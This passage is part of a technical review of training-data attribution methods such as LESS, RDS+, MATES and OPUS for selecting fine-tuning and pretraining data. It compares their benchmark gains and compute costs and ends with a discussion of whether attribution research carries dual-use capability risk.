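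A negative result would still be ambiguous, because selecting data by a poor estimate of influence can fail even if selecting by true influence would work. To find out whether the estimates are at fault, Matlin and colleagues suggest checking them against small models retrained on changed data.

The number of training runs needed is manageable. Across ten runs of BETR with a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the average score over the ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. With two runs per method, a half-point difference between methods would be about twice its standard error. Small models are noisier, and if their standard deviation is 0.4 points, the same precision would take about five runs per method.

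## Selecting data for a single domain or task

So far, attribution's advantage on narrow targets has been inconsistent, even though an influence score can favour examples that teach SQL or reading comprehension in Bengali and a filter for generally good text can't. The advantage is inconsistent because similarity search can use the same target examples with much less computing. LESS, a well-known attribution method for fine-tuning, beat similarity search in its original tests but lost to an improved version of it in a later comparison. In pretraining on code, selecting by predicted influence did no better than selecting at random.

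### How LESS works

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) chooses data for instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning in which a model learns from example requests and answers. It starts with a handful of examples of the target task, then searches a large pool for training examples whose gradients point in a similar direction.

LESS begins with a short warm-up that fine-tunes the model on a random 5% of the pool. The warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. For Llama-2-7B, the added parameters amount to less than 2% of the original 7 billion, so each gradient contains far fewer numbers. LESS saves the model after each of four passes through the warm-up data, computes every candidate's gradient with each saved version, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers with the kind of random projection that TRAK uses.

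Instruction tuning usually relies on Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. LESS therefore replaces each candidate's raw gradient with the update that Adam would make, much as OPUS later did in pretraining. For a candidate z and a target example t, the score is

Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(t; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ)),

where θᵢ are the parameters of the i-th saved version, ηᵢ is the average learning rate in that pass and Γ(z; θᵢ) is Adam's update for z.

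The cosine compares only the directions of the two vectors. Xia and colleagues chose it because short answers tend to have larger gradients, so an inner product would unfairly favour them. Suppose the target gradient is (3, 4), the update from a one-word answer is (10, 0) and the update from a long explanation is (1.5, 2). The one-word answer has the larger inner product with the target, 30 against 12.5, but the explanation has the larger cosine, 1 against 0.6.

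If the target has several subtasks, LESS averages the gradients within each subtask and ranks each candidate by its highest score on any of them. The model then trains on the top 5% of candidates.

### The result with 5% of the data

The pool held about 270,000 examples, none obviously from the target tasks, which were MMLU, TyDiQA and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). TyDiQA asks questions about passages in nine languages, and its target set had only one example per language. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives Llama-2-7B's scores.

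| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25, 5% | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| DSIR, 5% | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| Representation similarity, 5% | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS, 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

LESS beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.7 points, several times the variation between training runs. It beat BM25, the best of the similarity methods, by 1.7 to 3.5 points. When LESS skipped the warm-up and used gradients from the original model with no Adam adjustment, its average over the three tests fell from 49.3 to 46.2, almost the same as for random selection.

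Xia and colleagues claim that training on a selected 5% of the data often works better than training on all of it. When the same model did the scoring and the final training, this was true in five of nine comparisons across three models, but for Llama-2-7B it was true only on TyDiQA. They suggest that the full pool contains examples that are irrelevant or harmful for a given task.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so it is not a narrow target. These tests also don't measure how much performance a model loses outside its target. The loss can be large. For example, BETR's LAMBADA-only model did worse than one trained without selection.

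### Later tests with better similarity search

LESS outperformed representation similarity partly because it was compared with a weak version of that method, which used only the vector for each example's last token. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead averaged the vectors of all the tokens, giving later tokens more weight. They call this method RDS+.

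They also picked examples differently, going through the target examples in turn and adding the best-matching remaining training example for each. They used this procedure with both LESS and RDS+, selecting 10,000 of 200,000 examples separately for each of seven tasks. The table shows Llama-2-7B's scores on two of those tasks and its average over all seven.

| Selection method | TyDiQA | Code | Seven tasks |
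|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal shares per source | 50.7 | 27.9 | 42.2 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 52.4 | 27.7 | 42.1 |
| LESS | 57.5 | 19.6 | 44.2 |
| RDS+ | 52.3 | 31.8 | 46.4 |

Code accounts for 1.7 of the 2.2 points by which RDS+ beat LESS. Of the 148 problems in the code test, the RDS+ model solved 47 and the LESS model solved 29, fewer than the model trained on random data. Over the other six tasks, RDS+ led by only about half a point, which could easily be chance because each score comes from a single run.

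When Ivison and colleagues expanded the pool to all 5.8 million available examples, RDS+'s average rose to 50.5. They could not run LESS on that many because it required too much compute. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports a gain of about 1.4 points over RDS+ from a method that reduces the number of dimensions in the representations.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared LESS's gradients, RDS+ and embeddings on five models and five tasks, using the same selection procedure for all three. LESS did best on most tasks when the data came from Tulu V2, an older instruction dataset, but RDS+ and embeddings often matched or beat it on reasoning, code and mathematics when the data came from the newer Dolci Instruct. The benefit of targeted selection also shrank as the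 training set grew from 500 examples to 10,000, and random selection was often competitive at the larger sizes.

Another experiment by Nayak and colleagues helps explain the mixed results. They sorted the Tulu V2 pool into ten groups by closeness to the target and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS, loss on the target examples rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest, but the other two methods did not show this pattern. Yet on four of the five tasks, the closest group according to embeddings gave a better test score than the closest group according to LESS. LESS is good at finding data that lowers the target loss, but a lower loss doesn't always produce more correct answers. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they think is worse in instruction tuning because many tasks require long answers.

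### Counting the compute used for selection

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to compare selection methods at equal total compute. Their pool held about 96 million tokens, and their targets were MMLU, BBH and IFEval, which tests instruction following. Training a 7-billion-parameter model once on the whole pool takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token. The table gives their estimates of the compute needed to score the pool.

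| Selection method | Operations | Share of one training pass |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10⁸ | Almost none |
| Embeddings | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 38% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 206% |

When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS was consistently the best method. Once they included the compute for selection, BM25 and embeddings did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS's scoring took about twice as much compute as training on the entire pool, so a developer who wants one 7-billion-parameter model for one task could skip selection and train on the whole pool.

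LESS fared better when a small model selected data for a large one. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored data for a 70-billion-parameter model, LESS and perplexity both outperformed the simpler methods once the training set exceeded 5% of the pool. Yin and Rush estimate that gradient selection becomes worthwhile when the trained model is about ten times the size of the scoring model.

LESS also benefits from having many targets, because it can reuse the pool's gradients for each one. For 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, LESS matched the most efficient alternatives when Yin and Rush spread the scoring compute over 10 tasks, and surpassed them at 20. A developer with a single narrow target can't spread the compute this way.

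This objection may be weaker when the scoring models are much smaller. Nayak and colleagues used two models with 135 million parameters to select data for Llama-2-7B. The selected data matched or beat random data on all five tasks, and sometimes beat data that Llama-2-7B itself had scored. However, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model did no better than random selection on several tasks, and it isn't clear how to tell in advance which small models will work.

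RDS+ also takes substantial compute because it runs the model over the whole pool. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, the gains justified that compute only when the selected set had at least about 326,000 examples.

### Influence in code pretraining

Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already been trained, as did OPUS's science run with Qwen3-8B. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested influence on a 1.1-billion-parameter model that learned code from scratch, using 100 billion tokens. It measured each file's influence with MATES's one-step probing, which calculates how much the target loss falls after the model trains on that file.

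Code benchmarks usually run the model's programs to check whether they work, but doing this after every probe would take far too much compute. Xing and colleagues instead measured the loss on reference solutions to at most 200 problems per benchmark. The table shows the rank correlation between this loss and benchmark performance across 20 saved versions of the model, and the same correlation for ordinary training loss. A correlation of 1 would mean that the loss and the benchmark put the versions in the same order.

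| Benchmark | Target loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| HumanEval, Java | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| HumanEval, C++ | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| MBPP (Python) | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CrossCodeEval (Python) | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bird-SQL (database queries) | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The high correlations support the method only modestly, because almost any measure of progress would correlate with performance over a whole training run, as training loss does here. The correlations don't establish that a tiny change in loss after training on one file predicts a change in ability.

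Xing and colleagues ran a more direct test with 20,000 new files, 2,000 in each of ten computer languages. For each benchmark, they continued training the finished model on either the half with the highest influence or the half with the lowest. Over five repetitions, the top half generally gave better results on most of the seven benchmarks. The influence scores therefore contain useful information, but the experiment doesn't measure the gain over random selection because it didn't include a random half.

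Useful data differed greatly between tasks. The three HumanEval versions pose the same problems in different languages, so their influence scores correlated with one another above 0.5. Scores for MBPP had no notable correlation with those for the Python version of HumanEval, although both consist of Python problems. Correlations between DS-1000 and HumanEval were negative, from −0.11 to −0.38, so files that helped with one tended to hurt the other. Such conflicts can go unnoticed when the target set covers code in general.

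C++ files had the lowest average influence of all ten languages on the C++ version of HumanEval, as Python files did on the Python version and SQL files on Bird-SQL. Influence also varied most among files in the benchmark's own language, so Xing and colleagues recommend choosing carefully among them instead of just adding more. The low average for C++ probably doesn't mean that training on C++ makes a model worse at C++. One-step influence may be a poor guide to how much C++ to include, because a single step on one file is a noisy change and a file in the target's language probably has a larger effect on the parameters that matter for the target.

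### Overlap with other scores, and why prediction failed

Xing and colleagues found that perplexity and language-model ratings were only weakly related to a file's influence. When they grouped the files by perplexity, most groups had an average influence between −0.0004 and 0, while individual files within a single language commonly differed by more than that. GPT-4o also rated each file's educational value from 1 to 5. It gave about 90% of files a 1 or a 2, and average influence fell slightly as the rating rose from 1 to 4. Xing and colleagues didn't train models on the files these filters would select, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the filters choose worse data. Yin and Rush found a similar mismatch in fine-tuning, where LESS's selections overlapped least with those of the other methods.

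Xing and colleagues also tried MATES's shortcut for scoring a whole pool. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict influence using 20,000 files whose influence had been measured, then used its predictions to choose the next 20 billion training tokens. They repeated this until the main model had trained on 100 billion tokens. This method was not significantly better than random selection, even though the target problems came from the benchmarks themselves.

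RoBERTa predicted influence poorly. The rank correlation between its predictions and measured influence never exceeded about 0.16, compared with about 0.7 for the predictor in MATES's C4 experiment. Training on 80,000 measured files barely helped, so a shortage of examples doesn't seem to be the reason. Xing and colleagues suggest that the value of code depends on details too complex for such a small model, and that differences between tasks make prediction harder. If a file helps with HumanEval but hurts DS-1000, its average score hides both effects. Prediction might work better for a developer interested in only one of those benchmarks, because the score wouldn't combine conflicting effects.

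Influence scores also changed during training. Scores after 20 billion tokens had a correlation of only 0.26 with scores after 100 billion, though the correlation between scores after 80 and 100 billion was 0.69. Very high and very low scores were more consistent, especially those of harmful files. Removing these harmful files may be more practical than ranking the whole pool, since most files have an influence close to zero.

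### Why reading comprehension and code differ

TyDiQA is the one narrow target where LESS has repeatedly done best. LESS beat BM25 by 3.5 points in the original tests and RDS+ by 5.2 in Ivison and colleagues' comparison. Nayak and colleagues also found it ahead with both data pools, including the newer one, where it often lost on other tasks.

An example from Xia and colleagues suggests why. For a Bengali reading question, BM25 and representation similarity selected Bengali text from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS selected an English example that required finding an answer in a passage. The first two methods matched the language but not the skill being tested. LESS compares gradients, which were less affected by the language.

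Code is easier to recognise by its appearance. Ivison and colleagues found that when the target was code, RDS+ selected heavily from a set of coding instructions, as a developer would want. LESS may be at a disadvantage on code because it still tends to select shorter examples than RDS+ or embeddings, despite using the cosine. That tendency could suit TyDiQA, whose answers are short phrases from a passage, but not tasks that require a whole program. Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples partly explain why RDS+ and embeddings do well with larger training sets. If so, some of the difference between the methods comes from length, which a developer could control without computing any gradients.

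## What selection costs and whether the gain lasts at larger scale

Attribution methods designed for pretraining use a far smaller share of training compute than LESS did in Yin and Rush's fine-tuning tests. MATES adds about 28% to the compute needed to train a 410-million-parameter model and 13% for a 1-billion-parameter model, and OPUS reportedly adds 4.7%. Most of a solid gain in training efficiency remains after accounting for that added compute. It is less clear whether the gain lasts in much larger models, because the public tests of attribution are small and results from other selection methods suggest that strict selection matters less as training compute grows.

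### The break-even point

Suppose that reaching some level of performance takes compute C with the baseline's data. A method with a compute multiplier of m needs only C/m for training, but selection takes a further sC, where s is the cost of selection as a fraction of the baseline run. The net compute multiplier is

C / (C/m + sC) = 1 / (1/m + s).

With m = 1.75 and s = 0.07, this is 1 / (0.571 + 0.07), or about 1.56. The figures are illustrative. Both come from Group-MATES, but 1.75 is the largest saving in training tokens that Yu and colleagues report across three scales, and 0.07 is the overhead at one scale in an earlier version of the paper.

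If a method cuts the training compute needed to match the baseline by a factor of m, it breaks even when selection uses a fraction s = 1 − 1/m of the baseline's compute. That fraction is 43% at m = 1.75 and 9% at m = 1.1. Selection overhead therefore matters most when a developer already has a good filter and attribution improves on it only slightly.

Published multipliers differ in whether they include the compute used for selection. The 2.3 for MATES includes it, so subtracting the overhead again would count it twice. Group-MATES's 1.75 is based only on training tokens.

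The formula also assumes that selection takes a fixed amount of compute. OPUS scores text at every training step, so a shorter run needs less scoring, and OPUS's net multiplier is closer to m / 1.047. For m = 1.75, that gives 1.67, compared with 1.62 from the formula.

### Overheads compared

The MATES paper by Yu and colleagues lists the total compute for each method tested on C4. Subtracting the random-selection run's total gives the compute used for selection, which the table shows as a share of training compute.

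| Selection method | 410M model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| DSIR | 0% | 0% |
| Semantic deduplication | 23% | 8% |
| MATES | 28% | 13% |
| DsDm | 69% | 25% |
| QuRating | 315% | 113% |
| LESS | 3,780% | not tested |

(The paper's own figures for MATES are 21.7% and 11.5%, because it divides by the total including selection.)

Selecting data with LESS takes about 38 times as much compute as the training run because LESS computes gradients for every candidate text. Even if the selected data eliminated all training compute, at least 38 such runs would have to share the scores to offset the compute used for selection. DsDm's compute figure probably leaves out training its proxy model, since Yu and colleagues used a model that already existed.

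Attribution doesn't always take more compute than quality filtering. QuRating, a quality filter, took more than MATES or DsDm because it runs a language model over the pool. A fastText classifier takes far less. With vectors of 100 numbers, it needs about 200 operations per token to add up one word vector and one bigram vector. For the 1.64 trillion tokens in DCLM's 1B-1x pool, that makes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, or roughly a millionth of the training run. This rough count leaves out reading the text and looking up the vectors, which probably take most of the time in practice, but fastText can do that work on ordinary processors.

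Group-MATES falls between MATES and OPUS in the compute it uses for selection. Calculated from the figures Yu, Peng and colleagues report in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (2025), selection takes 14% of training compute at 400M-4x and 7% at 1B-1x.

OPUS keeps its overhead low partly by comparing gradients without building each one in full. It can do this because the gradient of a weight matrix for one token is the product of two vectors that training computes anyway. It also scores only 512 tokens of each sequence. If it keeps half of the candidates, as it does with Qwen3-8B, it scores two sequences for every one it trains on. Scoring both in full would add about 200% to training compute. Scoring 512 tokens of each adds about 4% for GPT-2 Large but about 17% for GPT-2 XL, whose sequences are only a quarter as long. These simple estimates ignore the target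 batch and the extra compute that attention needs on long sequences, but they suggest that the 4.7% overhead Wang and colleagues report may not carry over to models trained on shorter sequences.

### Why the share falls as models grow

Most of MATES's overhead at 410M comes from running BERT over the candidate pool. This takes 1.46 × 10¹⁹ operations at either model size, while training takes 6.35 × 10¹⁹ for the 410M model and 17.67 × 10¹⁹ for the larger one. The table splits each method's overhead into its main parts, again as shares of training compute.

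| Part of the work | MATES, 410M | MATES, 1B | Group-MATES, 400M-4x | Group-MATES, 1B-1x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring influence | 4.6% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Training the scoring model | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Scoring the pool | 23.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 2.7% |

The arithmetic is simple. To select D tokens while keeping a fraction r of the pool, a scoring model with Nₛ parameters has to read D/r tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 2NₛD/r operations. Training a model with N parameters on the selected tokens takes 6ND, so scoring costs

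Nₛ / (3rN)

of the training compute. The number of tokens cancels. If N grows tenfold and the scoring model stays the same, the share falls to a tenth.

Measuring influence takes more compute as the main model grows, because each measurement runs that model. Its share of training compute hardly changed between the two MATES runs and rose slightly between the two Group-MATES runs. For a 10-billion-parameter model, scoring the pool might take less than 1% of training compute, but measuring influence would still take 4% or 5% with the same number of measurements per training token. That share would fall if the developer kept the number of measurements fixed over a longer run.

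All of this assumes that a scoring model with about 100 million parameters will still work for much larger models. In the code experiment by Xing and colleagues, a model of about that size predicted influence very poorly. If bigger models need bigger scoring models, the share of compute spent on selection will fall more slowly or not at all.

### Which costs a developer can reuse

If n training runs use the same scores, s in the formula becomes s/n. Take DsDm's own multiplier of 2 over random selection and its 69% overhead in the 410M test. One run gives a net multiplier of 0.84, so the developer would have done better to select at random and train longer. Two runs that share the scores give 1.18, and ten give 1.76. (The multiplier and the overhead come from different experiments, so these numbers only illustrate the effect of sharing.)

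Quality filters benefit most from reuse. Penedo and colleagues scored FineWeb once and published the result as FineWeb-Edu, so later users don't have to repeat the scoring.

DsDm's scores are also reusable, as long as the next model has the same pool and target and is similar enough to the proxies. If only the target changes, the developer can keep the projected gradients of the training text and compute new ones for the target examples. MATES and OPUS scores are much less reusable. They are specific to one model at one point in training, so another run would need new ones.

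Developers also repeat runs for other reasons, such as tuning learning rates, and can reuse a fixed dataset for all of them. When data is selected during training, changing the learning rate also changes the data the model trains on, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a difference in results.

### Work that operation counts leave out

Measuring influence takes longer than its number of operations suggests. Yu and colleagues estimate that collecting MATES's 160,000 influence measurements for the 1B model takes about 14 hours on eight GPUs, compared with four days for the training run. If training also used eight GPUs, measuring influence took about 15% as long as training but needed only 4.7% as many operations. Updating a model on one text at a time uses a GPU much less efficiently than training on large batches.

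Extra machines can do the measuring and scoring in parallel, as the paper points out. But a run that updates its selection every 10,000 steps still has to wait for the new scores or continue training with the old ones. An hour of waiting is expensive on a cluster of thousands of GPUs, even though it adds no operations.

OPUS has a similar problem. At every step of the Qwen3-8B experiment, it gathers scores from all the GPUs before choosing which sequences to train on. Wang and colleagues also note that compressing gradients takes more compute with Muon than with AdamW, because Muon mixes the entries of each gradient matrix.

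Attribution also requires a lot of storage. Even after compression, DsDm's gradients take up about 7 terabytes for each of its four proxy models at two bytes per number, and a production data pool can be hundreds of times larger than DsDm's.

A fastText filter avoids nearly all of this. It produces a fixed dataset that engineers can inspect, check for leaked test questions and shuffle before training begins. With selection during training, engineers can't know exactly which data the model will train on until it has done so. That doesn't rule the method out, but a team planning a months-long run might reasonably want more than a one-point gain to justify using it.

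### Does the gain shrink in larger models?

Group-MATES's relative gain over random selection fell from 10.1% at 400M-4x to 4.2% at 1B-1x. If that decline continued, the gain would almost disappear for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Part of the decline comes from expressing the gain as a percentage. The baseline score rose from 21.4 to 29.5 between the two scales. If Group-MATES had gained the same 2.2 points at both, the relative gain would still have fallen to 7.3%.

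Chance could account for much of the rest. The gain fell from 2.2 points to 1.2, a drop of 0.9 when calculated from the unrounded gains. That calculation uses four separate training runs, two at each scale. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as is often the case for small models, the drop has a standard error of 0.8 points.

The smaller model also trained on about 80 tokens per parameter and the larger one on 20, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of training length. The range that Yu and colleagues later published, which includes 3B-1x, is consistent with either a gain that keeps shrinking or one that levels off after 1B.

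Other methods don't show a consistent pattern either. MATES gained 1.3 points over random selection at 410M and 1.1 at 1B, while BLISS gained 1.4 and 1.5 at the same sizes. From GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 XL, OPUS's gain on FineWeb fell from 2.1 points to 0.7 with AdamW but rose from 0.5 to 1.5 with Muon, so the trend from either optimizer alone is probably meaningless.

Gains in points are also hard to compare across scales. As a model gets better, each further point usually takes more compute, so the gain in points can shrink while the compute multiplier stays steady. Measuring the multiplier at several scales would be more informative, but it requires fitted curves like those for BETR, and none of the work described so far includes a comparable test of an attribution method.

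*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports BETR experiments with 6.7-billion-parameter models trained on either 140 billion or 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM's pool, which allows a comparison across training lengths. The table gives the difference in average accuracy on the ten main benchmarks, in points.

| Comparison | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
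| DCLM's classifier over no filter | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| BETR over no filter | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| BETR over DCLM's classifier | 1.3 | 1.7 |

With ten times as much training, the classifier lost more than two thirds of its lead over unfiltered text. The pool held 24 trillion tokens, so its top tenth was enough for a single pass, and repetition doesn't explain the loss. BETR's lead over the classifier did not shrink. These ten benchmarks were BETR's own targets, so the last row doesn't measure general ability, but it does show that the gain over random selection and the gain over a filter can change in different directions as training grows. For attribution, only the gain over random selection has been measured often enough to discuss a trend.

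### Larger models want milder filtering

A filter's cut-off should also depend on the compute budget. To test this, the BETR researchers kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC and fitted a separate curve of accuracy against compute for each. Keeping the top 3% worked best at small budgets, up to about 10²¹ operations. The top 10% was best around 10²², and the top 30% beyond about 10²³. A power law describes the shift:

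F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute in operations. Multiplying the compute by 16 doubles the share worth keeping. The law gives 4% at 10²⁰ and 22% at 10²³, which is consistent with 3% and 30% being the best of only four options.

The formula also agrees fairly well with DCLM's results. For the 7B-1x scale, which uses 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, it gives 11%, and Li and colleagues got their best result by keeping 10% rather than 15% or 20%. They used a different filter and pool, so the agreement may be partly luck.

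The result for 10²³ operations is an extrapolation, since the largest models behind the curves used 6 × 10²¹. If the law held at larger scales, the share of data to keep would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the largest training runs would do best with unfiltered data. According to the paper, however, a different curve may fit better as the share approaches 100%.

The law also assumes that the model and the training set grow together. When the researchers trained a fixed-size model for longer, the best cut-off changed much more slowly. Developers train many production models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so milder cut-offs may become the best choice later for those models.

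The BETR experiments assumed an unlimited supply of text, but in practice a shortage can force a less strict cut-off sooner. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains only about 630 billion tokens, so a training run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat it nearly 24 times.

The more of the pool a developer keeps, the less attribution can help. Suppose two methods rank the same pool differently. If each keeps 3%, their selections may have little text in common. If each keeps 80%, the selections must share at least 60% of the pool, and at 100% they are identical. A better ranking could still help a developer decide which texts to repeat, much as Olmo 3 repeats its higher-scoring documents, or when to show texts to the model.

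Keeping a larger share of the pool reduces the benefit of selection, but it also reduces the scoring overhead. A method that keeps 3% of the pool has to score about 33 tokens for every token it trains on, while one that keeps 30% has to score only about 3.

In the MATES paper, Yu and colleagues are more optimistic about large runs. They argue that large runs have more data to choose from and a greater need for efficiency, and that the compute used for selection matters less. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how well MATES would work for production models, and that training at that scale can bring new stability problems.

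### When small runs are a good guide

Developers use small runs to decide which selection method to adopt for a large one. In DCLM, scores at 1B-1x and 7B-1x correlated strongly (0.956), but a high correlation across good and bad methods doesn't guarantee the right order among the best ones. If the scores at 7B-1x had a standard deviation of 2 points, predictions from that correlation would typically be off by about 0.6 points. That is accurate enough to reject a bad filter but not to choose between two good methods half a point apart, a gap that is common when one of them is attribution.

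Small runs can also be biased towards strict filtering, because small models do best with it. A cut-off of 3% would come out best in a test at 10²⁰ operations, but the test wouldn't show the scale at which milder filters overtake it. Repeating the small runs wouldn't fix this, because the error is systematic.

Some benchmarks give no information at small scale. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the smallest scale at which models trained on most of the datasets beat guessing on MMLU is about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens. A selection method that mainly improves the knowledge MMLU tests could therefore look useless at 400 million parameters.

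A model trained on easy text has a low training loss whether or not the text is useful, so training loss can't replace benchmark accuracy for comparing datasets. The BETR paper instead fitted the loss on each benchmark's answers, which changes smoothly even while accuracy is stuck near chance, and then converted it into accuracy. It used this method at many scales, and single runs for quick comparisons. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025), which the BETR paper cites, compared the two approaches and favoured testing at a single scale. The better approach probably depends on whether the best dataset changes with compute. If it does, only tests at several sizes can reveal the change, but if it doesn't, a single small test can find the best dataset with less compute.

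Small models also serve as proxies that score individual documents. A proxy has to predict which documents will help a larger model, whereas a small run that compares methods only has to estimate a few averages accurately. In Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, DsDm kept its full gain until the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

That creates a trade-off between a proxy's accuracy and its compute. Under the break-even formula, a proxy that uses a quarter of the baseline's compute reduces a multiplier of 2 to at most 1.33, even before counting the compute for gradients. A much smaller proxy may give a lower m but a far better net result, so the most accurate proxy is not necessarily the best one for a developer.

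The only reliable way to check whether a small proxy is good enough is to train a larger model on its selection and another on a large proxy's selection. Comparing the documents the two proxies select is not enough, because similar selections can produce different models and dissimilar ones can produce equally good models. In the BETR study, DCLM's classifier and the version of BETR aimed at 39 benchmarks agreed on only 32% of their top tenth of documents, yet the resulting models were almost equally good. The two versions of BETR agreed on 47% and produced models with clearly different strengths.

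MATES and OPUS partly avoid the transfer problem by measuring influence on the model they are training. They still depend on transfer from small runs for all other choices, such as the target set, the sampling temperature and the share of text to keep.

### The largest tests and industrial use

The largest from-scratch test of the attribution methods discussed here is Group-MATES's run at 3B-1x, which means training a model with 3 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter and takes about 10²¹ operations. OPUS used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, but much less compute. It trained the already trained model on 1.5 billion more tokens, which took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a third of the compute for DCLM's 1B-1x scale.

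Production runs are much larger. LLaMA-3 8B, a small model for 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 700 times the compute of the Group-MATES run. BETR's longest runs came closer, at about 6 × 10²² operations, but BETR selects data by similarity and does not estimate influence.

Large AI companies take part in this research. Several of the people behind Group-MATES worked at Meta, and Yu and colleagues released the code through Meta's research account. The lead researcher on OPUS was an intern with Alibaba's Qwen team, and two senior researchers on the project have Alibaba addresses. These affiliations show that the companies are interested in the methods, but not that they have used them in a released model. The documented pipelines of 2025 and 2026 seem to rely on more conventional methods, such as Olmo 3's fastText scores. But leading laboratories publish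 little about how they choose their training data, so public papers are a poor guide to whether any already use attribution.

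## What the difference implies for dual-use risk

On the published evidence, attribution research adds fairly little to what anyone can already do with public filters and similarity search. The largest reduction in compute that Group-MATES reports on already filtered text equals about six months of ordinary progress, assuming the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. This suggests that the added risk is low, but no study appears to have measured how much attribution research raises the risk of harm. The argument for low risk is also weaker for narrow skills than for general capability.

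### Marginal risk and capability externalities

Marginal risk is the harm that a technology makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked the idea out for AI models that anyone can download. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk already is.
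3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the new technology adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examines seven misuse studies and finds that six leave at least one step of its risk assessment framework incomplete. It finds low marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing technology already poses, in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers and defenders have both had tools for it for years. It finds considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people made without consent, which open models have made much easier for non-experts to produce.

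The marginal risk of attribution-based selection depends on the baseline. Someone without any attribution method could still use DCLM's classifier and BETR, so a gain over random selection overstates that risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal-risk framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

A capability externality is a side effect of safety research that makes models generally more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give truthfulness as an example. A model may become more truthful by being more honest about what it knows, which is mainly a safety gain, or by knowing more, which is a capability gain. They think capability can help or harm safety, so they don't regard it as bad in itself. But they advise safety researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety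 and capability, and to prefer work that improves safety without raising general capability.

For an attribution method, the two measurements would be how reliably its scores can be used to find the training examples that cause an unwanted behaviour, and how much a model improves when a developer selects data with the same scores. Most of the attribution work described so far reports only one of them.

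### Why attribution raises the question

Suppose a model writes insecure code and its developer wants to know which training examples caused this. *Concept Influence* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is about this kind of tracing. The developer could use much the same calculation to find examples that make the model a better programmer. They would only need to change the target, then look for more of the examples it identifies instead of removing them.

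Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, come closest to assessing attribution's own dual use. They see "clear negatives" in its likely effect on capability, because better data selection would allow smaller and more efficient models, and faster AI development could increase large-scale risks in the short to medium term. They also see substantial potential benefits for alignment, which they think could be comparable to those of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in the long run, but say the answer depends on how much weight one gives to each. They base this on reasoning about what a working tool would allow and report no measurement of either effect.

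Cheng and colleagues observe that auditing a model by attribution requires access to its training data, which leading laboratories keep private for commercial and legal reasons. They therefore expect most laboratories to use attribution internally and not to offer it to the public. Selecting data for a new model doesn't require this access, because anyone can download web text. Outsiders may get the capability benefit of a published method without being able to audit the models they most want to check, which makes the balance look less favourable.

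### What interpretability researchers have argued about publication

Interpretability researchers have already debated whether to publish work that could add capability. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan started a long discussion with their forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. They favoured sharing work with high capability potential in a small circle first and publishing the rest widely.

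One commenter argued that the worry was overdone because so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing helps interpretability far more in relative terms. Another replied that it's "all one tech tree", just as reactors and bombs rely on the same quantum mechanics. On this view, interpretability research is harmless only until it works, because whatever lets researchers understand a network well enough to align it will also let them improve it.

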